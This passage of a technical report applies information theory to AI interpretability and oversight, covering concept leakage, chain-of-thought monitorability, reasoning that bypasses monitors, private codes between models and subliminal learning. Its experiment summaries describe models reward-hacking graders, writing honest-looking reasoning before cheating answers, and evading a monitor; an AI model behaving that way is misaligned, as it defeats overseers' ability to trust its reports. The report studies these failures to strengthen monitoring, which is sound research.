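With the penalty, the flexible models added the digits accurately from the concepts alone. Models whose final stage was a simple weighted sum could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. On CelebA, the highest accuracy among the weighted-sum models was 84.75 per cent with the penalty and 84.94 per cent without it. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for judging whether a face was young belonged to unlabelled side-channel numbers, whereas with it the largest weights went to concepts such as gray hair. Debot and Marra also tried an older technique that switches the side channel off at random during training, but it raised the score by less than the penalty did.

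The penalty makes a model rely less on its side channel for inputs like those in the training data, but information from an unusual input may still pass through it. A designer who needs a guarantee has to run the model in bottleneck mode and accept the resulting accuracy. The penalty is still useful in that case, because a model whose two modes mostly agree loses little accuracy in the switch.

### Scores that carry more than their names

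A concept model without a bypass can fail in a different way. Its answer Y depends on X only through the concept layer, so the chain from X through the layer to Y is intact. But the final stage reads the layer's numerical values, and if these carry more information than the concepts the designer counted, premise 3 is false, because the designer's B leaves out some of what crosses the channel.

In the three-bit example, suppose the layer is a single score meant to give the probability that the top bit is 1. The encoder outputs 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 or 0.93 when the top bit is 1, and 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 or 0.13 when it is 0. It uses the second decimal place to record the other two bits. The score always rounds to the correct top bit, so measured concept accuracy is 100 per cent, but the final stage can still recover all three bits of X.

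Researchers call this concept leakage. Two of the three training methods that Koh and colleagues compared train the final stage on real-valued scores, which makes leakage possible. In the third, the independent bottleneck, the final stage learns from the true yes-or-no labels, so it cannot learn to use extra information encoded in the scores' decimals.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* states the missing condition precisely. Let C be the true values of the concepts and Z the scores in the layer. Ordinary training asks that each score be enough to predict its concept. It does not ask that the score contain nothing else, and a score that encoded the entire image would satisfy it. The additional requirement is

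I(Z;X|C) = 0,

which the paper imposes on each score and its own concept. This is equivalent to saying that X → C → Z is a Markov chain, or that p(z|c) = p(z|x): once the true concept is known, the image gives no further help in predicting the score. The true concept now stands in the middle of the chain, where the earlier argument had the message. If each score meets the condition and any noise in the scores is independent, the full chain is X → C → Z → Y, and the answer carries at most one bit about X for each yes-or-no concept. This is what people usually assume when they call the layer a bottleneck.

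### What a real-valued layer can hold

Counting possible messages gives no useful limit for such a layer. If a deterministic network's scores had unlimited precision, log₂|B| would be infinite, as it was for the fair representations that Cerrato and colleagues studied. On a computer the limit is finite but still too large to be useful. The bird model of Koh and colleagues has 112 attributes, and at the common precision of 32 bits per number, its scores can hold 3,584 bits. Their knee x-ray dataset contains 36,369 images, and a serial number for each would take 16 bits, half the capacity of the single score for bone spurs.

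Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the final stage reads it restores the size bound. The 112 scores then carry at most 112 bits, and the three-bit example is back to 1 bit. However, the final stage loses any indication of how confident the encoder was. Rounding also limits only the amount of information, so an encoder can still set one attribute to the wrong value to signal something else.

If the encoder adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, differences of 0.01 become almost undetectable, and the second decimal place in the three-bit example would carry less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. The size of the scores must also be limited, because an encoder could otherwise make the noise negligible by multiplying all its scores by a million. By Shannon's formula for a channel with Gaussian noise, a score with a mean square of 9 carries at most ½ log₂(1 + 9) = 1.66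 bits when the noise has a variance of 1.

The remedy in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* is to add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score and a penalty to the training. Each score has a target of +3 if its concept is present and −3 if it is absent, far enough apart for the concept to survive the noise. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the score given the image and a distribution centred on the target. With this noise, it equals half the squared distance between the score before noise and its target. The average penalty is an upper bound on the information the score carries about the image beyond its concept, so if the squared distance averages 0.1, the leak is at most 0.07 bits.

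To measure the effect, the team left some known properties of the images out of the concept list. They then estimated how much of the uncertainty about these properties someone who already knew the concepts could remove by looking at the layer. The table compares ordinary concept models with the strictest version of the remedy on five image datasets. Its leakage columns cover omitted properties that help with the task.

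| Dataset | Concept accuracy, ordinary model | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strictest remedy | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, strictest remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 100% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 100% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 96.3% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 98.1% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

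The MPI3D row shows that an ordinary concept model can be misleading about how far its concepts explain its answers. All of its concepts and almost all of its answers were correct, but accuracy fell by three quarters when the leak was closed. Two other designs in the same experiments, which compute concept scores but pass on only discrete predictions, both reached 24.2 per cent. This close agreement between different methods suggests that these concepts can support an accuracy of only about a quarter, and that the rest came from information in the decimals of the scores.

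Ordinary models also kept information irrelevant to their task. On Shapes3D, observing the layer removed 20.6 per cent of the uncertainty about orientation, which the task did not involve. The remedy reduced this figure to zero even at its mildest setting. A designer therefore cannot assume that training will discard a secret because the task does not require it.

On CIFAR-10 the remedy removed hardly any of the leakage, probably in part because the networks got about 15 per cent of the concepts wrong. If a score is wrong for a reason other than noise, it depends on something in the image besides its concept, so I(Z;X|C) can't be zero, however strong the penalty. The zeros for MPI3D and Shapes3D may be underestimates, since the team measured leakage by training small networks to recover the omitted properties, and a better decoder might find something that these networks missed.

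### Leakage scores that miss a bypass

A common score for leakage measures only what the layer reveals about the correct label. *CBM-Bench* (2026) defines the score for one concept as the information its predicted value carries about the label minus the information its true value carries, with the difference divided by the label's entropy. Negative results count as zero, and the final score is the average over concepts.

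Such a score can be low because the model bypasses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports 0.0523 for an ordinary concept model and 0.0017 for an energy-based one. The energy-based model predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept predictions leak almost nothing. Averaging over concepts also hides any code spread across several concept scores, since two scores can each be uninformative about the label but reveal it together.

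A more direct check is to replace all the predicted concepts with their true values and see whether the answers get worse. They should not if the final stage uses what the concepts mean. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) combines this check with one that shuffles the concepts, which should lower a sound model's accuracy to chance. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage in these tests. A well-known model that finds its concepts without human labels leaked strongly, because its final stage predicted the class from continuous scores.

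### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. It counts bypasses as a form of leakage and proposes that some leakage is benign.

Benign leakage has two conditions. Suppose that each concept's representation splits into a part that stands for the concept and a residual, and write R for all the residuals and T for the correct label. The first condition, sufficiency, is

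I(T;R|C) ≈ I(T;X|C),

which means that the residuals hold everything useful about the label that the concepts leave out. The second, localization, is that what each concept says about the label sits in its own part of the representation, so that a person who corrects the concept changes the right thing. The network computes the residuals from the image, so by the data processing inequality the left-hand side can never exceed the right. Here the theorem sets a ceiling that the designer hopes to reach, whereas a safety argument would want the left-hand side to be zero.

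To get close to the ceiling, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term for the model's error on the label when all its concepts are set to their true values. Since the concepts are already correct, the model can reduce this error only by storing other useful information in the residuals or by making better use of what it has. In one test on the bird dataset, the model was given 22 of the 112 attributes and had 500 additional unlabelled numbers. It named the species correctly 73.31 per cent of the time, against 47.61 per cent for an independent bottleneck with the same 22 concepts. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model also responded better when people corrected its concepts.

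Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights behind each species in the two models. An average of 4.31 of the five matched, about as many as between two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points (4.45). Without the extra training term, an average of 2.01 matched. The paper concludes that the leaky model uses concepts in much the same way as the one without leakage, and that it is hard to say in what sense the leaky model is less interpretable.

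This is good evidence that a leaky model can be accurate and still respond properly to corrections. It is weaker evidence that people can read the model's reasoning. Hundreds of small weights can have a larger combined effect than five large ones, and the 26-point gap in accuracy suggests that the unlabelled numbers often determine the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are incomplete, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. That seems to confuse explaining the model's prediction with explaining the correct answer. The concepts may not explain why a bird belongs to its species, but if nothing leaks, they do explain why the model gave its answer, even when that answer is wrong.

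Espinosa Zarlenga calls the safety concerns about leakage legitimate, among them that it may help a model exploit spurious correlations and violate fairness or privacy, but says they apply to neural networks in general. The paper's argument doesn't help a designer who added the bottleneck to keep a secret from the final stage, because benign leakage keeps whatever helps to predict the label, which may include the secret.

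### One activation in a transformer

At each layer, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, holds one activation, a list of numbers, for every token of the text so far. If the latest token's activation contained everything the model was about to use, that activation would be a bottleneck. A monitor could then read it, or a designer could restrict it, and the data processing inequality would cover the rest of the computation.

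The next layer reads the activation at the current position and, through the attention mechanism, the activations at earlier positions, so information can reach it without passing through the current activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) makes this point while deriving limits on tools that describe a single activation in English. Suppose a prompt gives the three binary digits of X at three different positions, and the latest activation at some layer holds only the top bit. The next layer can still read the other two digits from their positions. A description of the latest activation can therefore reveal at most one bit about X, while the model's answer may reveal all three.

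The activations of one layer at all positions together form a valid bottleneck, because each layer takes input only from the layer below it. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that this set determines the distribution of the next token, and found no difference in output when they transplanted it between runs. But the set is large. In one model with 4 billion parameters, an activation is 2,560 numbers of 16 bits, or 40,960 bits, so the size bound for a prompt of 1,000 tokens is about 41 million bits. A single activation is a valid bottleneck only after the last layer, where no attention remains, and only for the next token.

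The other positions carry information in practice as well as in principle. Language models save work by caching intermediate results for each token and reusing them when processing later tokens. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, gave five models a secret code followed by filler text and let the cache hold only the latest 512 tokens. They then asked for the code just after its own entry had become inaccessible. With four options, guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. The weakest model scored 32 per cent, Mistral 7B 97 per cent and Muse Glimmer 30B 100 per cent, because entries for later tokens had absorbed the code while it was still available. Deleting a secret's own entry from the cache therefore does not put the secret out of the model's reach. When DeLise and Cromelin instead recomputed the entries from the last 512 tokens alone, with the code just outside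 that window, average accuracy was 24.4 per cent.

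## Shared context

Most systems built on language models don't try to hide the source from the component behind the bottleneck. That component can still read the source, or other text that depends on it, so it can get information about the source even if the message carries none. In the three-bit example, a reader who can see X has all three bits whatever B contains, so both bounds can fail.

Chain of thought is the main case, because a model writing its answer can attend to the prompt as easily as to its reasoning. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) describe how a model can switch its answer to match a misleading hint in the question while its reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint. They took hard science questions on which a hint had changed the answer, and had four other language models judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the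 hint's influence. The judges found that it did in 89.4 per cent of cases for Qwen3-8B, but in only 54.3 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B.

Jia and colleagues set three requirements for reasoning that a monitor can rely on. The reasoning should be sufficient, meaning it leaves little doubt about the answer. It should be complete, meaning I(X;Y|B) is close to zero, which is the Markov condition. And it should be necessary, meaning that changing it changes the answer. Sufficiency and necessity do not imply completeness, because a model can depend heavily on its reasoning and still take a hint directly from the prompt.

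This limits what experiments that tamper with the reasoning can show. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), removing a single step from the reasoning of OpenAI's o4-mini changed the answer 74 to 88 per cent of the time on five of six tasks, while the steps that Grok-4 and Gemini wrote mostly had no effect on the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably got what it needed from the prompt or the remaining steps. If the answer changes, the text matters, but the model may still have a second path to the answer. Models may also develop a bypass without being rewarded for it. In the synthetic experiments of *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), models reasoned step by step early in training, but prolonged training seemed to push them towards skipping steps.

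### What the reasoning adds to the prompt

Reasoning that is not a bottleneck can still help a monitor, and Anwar, Bakker and colleagues work out how much in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. Their diagram has an arrow from the prompt X to the reasoning B, arrows from both X and B to the answer Y, and arrows from X and Y to an attribute A the monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor reads the prompt and the reasoning but not the answer.

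The relevant quantity for this monitor is I(B;Y|X), which they write as I(Z;O|X), rather than I(B;Y). Suppose that in the three-bit example the answer repeats X and the reasoning restates the top bit. Then I(B;Y) is 1 bit, but I(B;Y|X) is 0 because someone who has read the prompt learns nothing from the reasoning. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) arrives at the same quantity while trying to make reasoning shorter. Standard compression methods assume a Markov chain that attention breaks, which the paper calls the "Attention–Markov Incompatibility". To resolve this, it treats the prompt as side information that the answering stage always has, and rewards the reasoning only for what it adds.

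Anwar and colleagues prove a limit on how much the reasoning can improve the monitor's accuracy. The best monitor that sees only the prompt guesses the most probable value of A given x. The best monitor that also sees the reasoning guesses the most probable value given x and b. If δ is the difference between their average accuracies, then

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2·I(A;B|X)),

with the information measured in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats). The lower limit holds because a monitor can always ignore the reasoning. The upper limit takes three steps:

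1. For any two distributions p and q over the values of A, the highest probability in p exceeds the highest in q by at most the sum of the absolute differences, Σ|p(a) − q(a)|.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, that sum is at most √(2·D(p‖q)), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
3. Take p to be the distribution of A given x and b, and q the distribution given x alone. The average of D(p‖q) is then I(A;B|X), and because the square root is a concave function, the average of the roots is at most the root of the average.

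The first step is looser than necessary by a factor of two. Probabilities sum to 1, so whatever p gains at its peak it must lose elsewhere, and the difference between the peaks is at most half the sum of the absolute differences. The limit can therefore be halved to √(I(A;B|X)/2). If the prompt leaves a yes-or-no attribute at even odds and the reasoning determines it, accuracy rises by 50 points on 1 bit of information. The original limit allows 118 points, which excludes nothing, and the halved one allows 59. For 0.01 bits, the two limits are 12 points and 6.

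Positive information between the reasoning and the answer is necessary for any improvement but not sufficient. Since A depends only on the prompt and the answer, the two-way expansion gives

I(B;Y|X) = I(A;B|X) + I(B;Y|A,X).

The first term on the right cannot exceed the left-hand side, which is the data processing inequality with the prompt held fixed. So if the reasoning gives no information about the answer beyond what the prompt gives, it also gives none about the attribute. But the last term may account for all the information. If the reasoning behind a program reveals only the program's variable names, I(B;Y|X) is positive but the reasoning does not help a monitor detect cheating. Even information about the attribute may not make the monitor more accurate. Suppose the chance of cheating is 10 per cent given the prompt, and the reasoning moves it to either 0 or 20 per cent. The reasoning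 then provides 0.11 bits of information about cheating, but the best guess is still "no cheating" in both cases, so accuracy stays at 90 per cent.

A real monitor can also do worse than the ideal one by misjudging which answer the reasoning leads to or whether that answer has the attribute. Anwar and colleagues bound the resulting loss by the sum of two terms, one for each mistake. The first term is zero when a model monitors itself, because the monitor and the monitored model interpret the text in the same way. However, the main theorem gives an upper bound on what monitoring can achieve, and a designer who wants assurance of safety needs a lower bound.

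### Rewarding informative reasoning

The theory suggests training a model to keep I(B;Y|X) high. Anwar and colleagues do this by having the model write 16 pieces of reasoning for each prompt. For an answer y that followed reasoning b, the estimate is

Î = log P(y|b,x) − log( (1/16) Σ P(y|bₖ,x) ),

where the sum runs over all 16. The estimate is high when the answer is likely given its own reasoning and unlikely given the others. They divide it by the length of the answer, scale and cap it, and add it to the reward. Nobody has to label any answer as honest or dishonest.

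The three tasks used to test the method each offer a way to cheat. In MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the model sees two tests and can write a program that just returns their expected outputs. A hidden third test detects this. In BigMath, the grader accepts any negative number as well as the correct answer. In the Lean task, the model translates a mathematical statement into the proof-checking language Lean, and an empty statement that compiles earns full reward. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and another Qwen2.5 model served as the monitor. The table gives results at the end of training.

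| Task | Reward | Monitor accuracy | Cheating rate | Genuine success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Task only | 92.5% | 95.7% | 3.3% |
| MBPP | Task and monitor's approval | 28.5% | 72.0% | 25.4% |
| MBPP | Both, plus information | 88.9% | 11.9% | 71.2% |
| BigMath | Task only | 31.9% | 99.1% | 0.6% |
| BigMath | Task and monitor's approval | 6.4% | 96.9% | 1.4% |
| BigMath | Both, plus information | 94.3% | 1.3% | 19.0% |
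| Lean | Task only | 16.0% | 85.1% | 13.6% |
| Lean | Task and monitor's approval | 0.8% | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| Lean | Both, plus information | 51.2% | 25.7% | 23.3% |

On BigMath and Lean, the models produced misleading reasoning even when the reward did not depend on the monitor. They wrote what looked like honest working and then gave an answer that exploited the grader. Rewarding the monitor's approval made this worse. On MBPP, the monitor's accuracy fell to almost exactly the share of answers that did not cheat, as it would if the monitor passed nearly every answer.

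The information term greatly reduced cheating on all three tasks, likely because the two added rewards work together. One discourages reasoning unrelated to the answer and the other discourages reasoning that admits to cheating, so honest work becomes the easiest way to earn both. The monitor's accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The cheating rate on MBPP was 11.9 per cent, so a monitor that always answered "no cheating" would be right 88.1 per cent of the time, less than a percentage point below the real monitor. On BigMath it would be right 98.7 per cent of the time, which is more often than the real monitor. The experiments mostly show that the model cheats less, and only to a small extent that the monitor catches more cheating.

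Anwar and colleagues also had a language model rate, from 0 to 4, how completely the reasoning accounted for the answer. Compared with training for the monitor's approval alone, adding the information term raised the rating from 1.67 to 2.60 on MBPP and from 0.97 to 2.47 on Lean, but only from 3.27 to 3.33 on BigMath. A high rating evidently does not mean that the reasoning reveals where the answer came from, since almost every answer in the BigMath run rated 3.27 was a cheat that the monitor missed.

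A model can also raise the estimate by copying its answer into its reasoning. On Lean, 53 per cent of the reasoning texts contained the entire answer, compared with none when the model was rewarded for genuine success. The copies seem to have been drafts, and the monitor's accuracy stayed about the same when they were deleted.

Hidden codes are a more serious worry, because the estimate depends on how well the model, rather than a person, can read the model's text. In a further test on simple equations, the reward favoured correct answers whose reasoning the monitor predicted would fail. Without the information term, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to leave out steps. It still solved nearly 60 per cent of the equations, but the monitor rejected almost all of its reasoning. Of five runs with the term, one stopped misleading the monitor, three partly stopped, and one produced text that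 the monitor could not follow. That last run had by far the highest information estimate, although the model could no longer solve the equations.

### Taking the question away

The answer can depend directly on the prompt even when I(B;Y|X) is high, so a high value does not make the reasoning a bottleneck. Suppose the reasoning contains the result of a coin toss, and the answer consists of that result followed by the top bit of X. The reasoning provides 1 bit of information about the answer beyond what the prompt provides, but the prompt also provides 1 bit beyond what the reasoning provides. Only changing what the answering stage reads can rule out a direct path from the prompt to the answer.

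Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, make that change. The model reads the question and writes a reasoning text of limited length. The system then deletes the question, and the model has to produce the answer from the text alone. (The name refers to the chain from question to text to answer. Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, use "Markovian" differently, for tasks whose successive steps form a Markov chain.)

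The reward is the log-probability of the correct answer given the trained model's text, minus the log-probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to that answer given its own text. A penalty discourages the trained model from writing very differently from the frozen copy. Viteri and colleagues also trained a second model in the same way but kept the question in its context. Both trained models started from Llama 3.1 8B.

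| Dataset | Length limit (tokens) | Before training | Question removed | Question kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 100 | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 150 | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 50 | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 50 | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 150 | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

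The differences on the last three datasets are well within the margin of error. The gain over the untrained model probably overstates how much the reasoning improved. The untrained model's score of 21.4 per cent on MMLU is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so it must have been failing partly because it had never had to answer in this format.

Removing the question clearly lowered accuracy on MMLU, where the best variant reached 62.8 per cent, 6 points below the model that kept the question. On GSM8K, the training recipe may be responsible for the lower accuracy. A simpler version of the method, which also removes the question but leaves out one term of the gradient, reached 62.2 per cent there, about level with the model that kept the question. This difference between the benchmarks is plausible, since a question about law or medicine may depend on a detail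 of wording that a summary omits, while a school mathematics problem depends on a few numbers.

Viteri and colleagues then corrupted the reasoning by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, and cutting off the beginning or end. On average, accuracy fell further for the model without the question than for the model with it, by 25.0 points on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU. On the addition task it fell 1.5 points less. Both models wrote out running totals on that task, and replacing a fifth of the characters made about half of each model's correct answers wrong. One would expect a larger loss without the question, because only the other model can still use the question when the text is gone. The tests confirm that the answering stage relies on the text, but they don't show whether it relies on the reasoning in the text.

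The third experiment tested whether other models could use the text. As Llama trained on GSM8K, its reasoning made the correct answers more probable for Mistral, for Phi-3.5 Mini and even for GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. Viteri and colleagues take this as evidence against a hidden code, since GPT-2 could hardly decode a sophisticated one. That inference seems right but limited, because both mathematical examples in the paper end by stating the answer in plain words, and any model can copy a number from the end of a text. The other models' success shows that the conclusion is legible but leaves open whether the earlier steps produced it.

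### What a restored chain leaves open

Deleting the question makes I(X;Y|B) zero, provided nothing else in the context depends on the question. The text may still not be an explanation. The same weights write and read it, so the two stages could share a private code. The text may also be long enough to contain the question.

At about 17 bits per token, the 100-token limit on GSM8K allows about 1,700 bits. One of the printed examples, a 33-word question about the weights of two frogs, would easily fit. The trained model's text for this question begins by restating both facts in it, but then works through the problem. If a text only copied the question, the Markov condition would hold exactly, corrupting the text would ruin the answer, and other capable models would find the text useful. The text would pass every test above but explain nothing, because the model would work out the answer from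 the copied question without showing the steps.

Viteri and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a model cannot solve a hard problem in the few steps of computation it has while reading, so it needs the text for its working, and space spent copying the problem is wasted. This is convincing for adding fifteen numbers, but much weaker for tasks that a model can do without written reasoning. Anwar and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B solved 68.4 per cent of the MBPP problems without any reasoning and 69.4 per cent with it, so a copy of such a problem would serve almost as well as reasoning about it. The only tight limit on text length in the experiments of Viteri and colleagues is on a different task, continuing Wikipedia articles, where 50 tokens must stand in for 200. They claim only that the text is sufficient for the answer, and they grant that a model could settle on an answer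 while reading the question and then write a justification that happens to be correct.

In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) keep the question in place instead of deleting it, but block attention to it while the model writes its answer. They combine this with training on altered examples, such as reasoning that leads to a different answer or a question with a misleading cue added. They report that faithfulness, measured by tests such as cutting the reasoning short, rose by 37 per cent on average over the strongest earlier methods.

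Blocking attention to the question closes the direct path, but the answering stage still reads the activations for the reasoning tokens, which the model computed while it could attend to the question. A 40,960-bit activation can hold over 2,000 times as much information as a 17-bit token. In the three-bit example, the reasoning could be the single word "so" for all eight values of X, with all three bits in the activation for that word. A person who reads the text then sees only part of what the answering stage receives, so premise 3 fails.

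Wang, Yao and colleagues recognize this and count such information as having passed through the reasoning. They also tried deleting the question, but blocking attention gave better accuracy and faithfulness. We would expect the higher accuracy if the activations still carried the question. Deletion is safer for a designer who wants people to be able to read everything that reaches the answer, because it requires the system to discard the cache as well as the question and recompute the activations from the text alone.

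Jia and colleagues use even weaker measures. One of their methods blocks the same attention only while training updates the model's weights. Another leaves the computation unchanged and blocks only the training signal along that path. Both discourage the model from learning to bypass its reasoning, but the model still sees the whole prompt in use, so neither method supports a bound.

### Other ways for context to return

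Deleting the user's question is not enough if another input still carries its content. Retrieved documents can do this, and the problem is easy to miss. Suppose a search tool uses the question to find relevant pages, and the answering stage receives the pages and the reasoning but not the question. If the tool would fetch a different page for each of the eight values of X, the choice of page reveals all three bits, even if none of the pages mentions X. The Markov chain still holds if the tool instead searches with the bottleneck message, in a collection that does not depend on X.

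Shared transcripts cause the same problem in systems with several agents. The restricted channel that Jacob and colleagues designed against prompt injection would achieve nothing if the software also gave the privileged model a log of the whole session, including the untrusted reviews. A long conversation has the same effect on Markovian training's guarantee, because people repeat and rephrase what they ask. A system that deletes the latest question but keeps earlier turns may still show the model most of that question.

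A model's answers can depend on its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text, even when a monitor is not shown that prompt. In the BigMath experiments, the system prompt said that negative answers would earn higher rewards. The monitor's template included the problem and the reasoning but not the system prompt, so the monitor could not see the instruction that explained the answers. Measuring information across many problems would not have revealed the instruction's influence either, because the instruction was the same every time. A constant has zero entropy, so it shares no information with any other variable. To detect the influence of a system prompt, a tester has to treat it as part of X and vary it.

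## Shared weights and joint training

"Learn" has two meanings in the claim that a component can learn only what the channel lets through. At run time, a component learns about X by inferring it from the message it reads. In training, it learns about X when an optimizer fits its weights to data that contain X or something related to it. A run-time bottleneck limits only the inference. The training data usually reached the component by another route, and any information the weights retain from them is part of the side input S, although few designers would list the weights among a component's inputs.

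### What a decoder remembers

An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an input x into a message b and a decoder D that is trained to rebuild x from b. Training usually minimizes the squared error ‖D(b) − x‖². The gradient that updates the decoder's weights contains the factor D(b) − x, so every update depends on x directly, whatever b contains. Suppose the encoder is broken and always sends the same message, so the bottleneck carries 0 bits. The decoder still learns to output the average training image, and if there is only one training image, it learns to reproduce that image exactly.

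Even when the bottleneck works, the decoder can store many images and use the message to pick one. Twenty bits are enough to select one of 1,048,576 images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels takes 24,576 bits, so a network with 1.6 billion parameters of 16 bits each can store about a million of them uncompressed. A decoder that has memorized these images can turn a 20-bit message into a complete picture. The output stays within the size bound because X has only 20 bits of entropy for someone who already has the collection. But a designer who sets a 20-bit limit probably has in mind a reader without the collection, who would get at most a very rough sketch from the message.

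The three-bit example allows an exact account. Suppose that only two of the eight values ever occur, say 010 and 101, and that the decoder knows this from its training. It reads the top bit and recovers all of X. An outsider who knows only that one value starts with 0 and the other with 1 still considers all eight values possible, and for that person the sum is

I(X;S) + I(X;B|S) = 2 + 1 = 3 bits.

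The decoder gets two bits from the weights and one from the message. The outsider would expect a one-bit message to at most double the chance of guessing X, but the decoder always guesses it correctly.

Real networks can behave this way. In *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (2018), a network trained on ten small photographs returned one of those ten when given an arbitrary image. Its output was a whole photograph but carried at most 3.3 bits about the input. *How Much Training Data is Memorized in Overparameterized Autoencoders?* (2023) used trained autoencoders to restore images with missing pixels. The method could accurately restore only images from the training set. The missing pixels must have come from the weights, since the damaged image did not contain them.

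Memorization also complicates attempts to measure what a layer holds by training a decoder to rebuild the input from it. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a decoder large enough to memorize its training set can also fit noise. As a control, the paper trains the same kind of decoder on shuffled targets, so that there is no real relationship to learn, and scores it on unseen inputs.

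### Private codes

Weights can also break the measured bound without containing anything about X. Two parts of a system that train together have to agree on what each message means, but nothing requires them to agree on something an outsider would guess. In the three-bit example, suppose that an encoder and a decoder settle on a code in which four of the eight values send a 0 and the other four send a 1. There are 70 such codes, and sending the top bit is only one of them. To an observer who considers all 70 equally likely, the message is independent of X, because half of the codes assign a 1 to any given value. The decoder, which has the code in its weights, still gains one bit:

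I(X;B) = 0, but I(X;B|S) = 1.

The size bound holds because the code is independent of X. A shared random key would have the same effect, but it could change with every message. Because a code in the weights is fixed, an observer who collects enough messages and the corresponding values of X can infer the code.

Denamganaï looked for private codes in natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in English. One model, the writer, produces the description, and a second, the reader, rebuilds the activation from it. Because the two train together, their descriptions could drift away from ordinary English, and a good reconstruction score would not reveal the drift. Denamganaï therefore tested whether the reader could use the description to pick out the true account of a conversation from edited versions, then repeated the test with a reader that had trained with a different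 writer. For descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations, the replacement did no worse than the original reader. For Gemma-3-12B, the original reader did better when the true account kept its original wording, so that writer and reader seem to have a partly private code.

### Known and unknown weights

What a reader can learn from a model's activations also depends on whether the reader knows the weights. Let θ be the weights, T the text so far, H all the activations that the model has computed from that text, and A any fact a monitor wants to know. For a transformer, Denamganaï shows that

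I(A;H|θ) = I(A;T|θ).

Given the weights, the text determines the activations, and the activations determine the text because each token can be read back from its representation in the first layer. Since each is a function of the other, the data processing inequality applies in both directions, so the text and the activations must carry the same amount of information about any other variable. Someone who knows the weights and has enough computing power to use them learns nothing from the activations that they couldn't learn from the text.

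A monitor that doesn't know a model's weights can learn more from the activations than from the text. Suppose a supplier delivers either an ordinary model or one fine-tuned to give bad advice, with equal probability, and a user asks it a question. The question contains no information about which model the supplier sent. The activations might differ enough between the two models to identify it, in which case they carry one bit that the text lacks.

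One fact of this kind in Denamganaï's experiments is whether a hint in the prompt caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The transcript does not determine this, but a simple linear classifier could detect it in the activations. Someone with the weights can find out by running the model again without the hint, which is how Denamganaï obtained the correct labels.

A user wrote the question in the supplier example, so it could not depend on the model. But text that a model writes depends on its weights and instructions, so it can carry information about them to a reader equipped to use it. A copy of the same model may be such a reader.

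### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a language model picks up a trait of another model from data that seem unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves owls, and the teacher then continues lists of numbers. In one example, it continued 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 with 654, 823, 571 and 298. The experimenters discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format, then fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher and never sees the system prompt, but it often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

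This result is consistent with the data processing inequality, even though the student's answers reveal something about the teacher that the numbers do not appear to contain. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, describe the process as a chain from trait to data to trait. In this report's notation, the teacher's trait is X, the filtered lists are B, the student's answers are Y and the student's starting weights are S. The experimenters choose the trait after the base model is finished, so S is independent of X and the size bound holds. However, the bound is too large to rule out the transfer, because ten thousand lists of ten three-digit numbers can hold about a million bits and naming one of 16 animals takes 4.

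The inequality also requires that

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;B|S),

so the lists must carry information about the trait for a reader that has the base model's weights. They do, because the filter removed the visible meaning and left the information. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, prove this for unfiltered data. They keep the base model fixed, give it a candidate system prompt s, and measure how badly it then predicts the teacher's replies. If s* is the teacher's actual prompt and q a request for numbers, the expected loss is

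loss(s) = constant + average over q of D(P(·|q,s*) ‖ P(·|q,s)).

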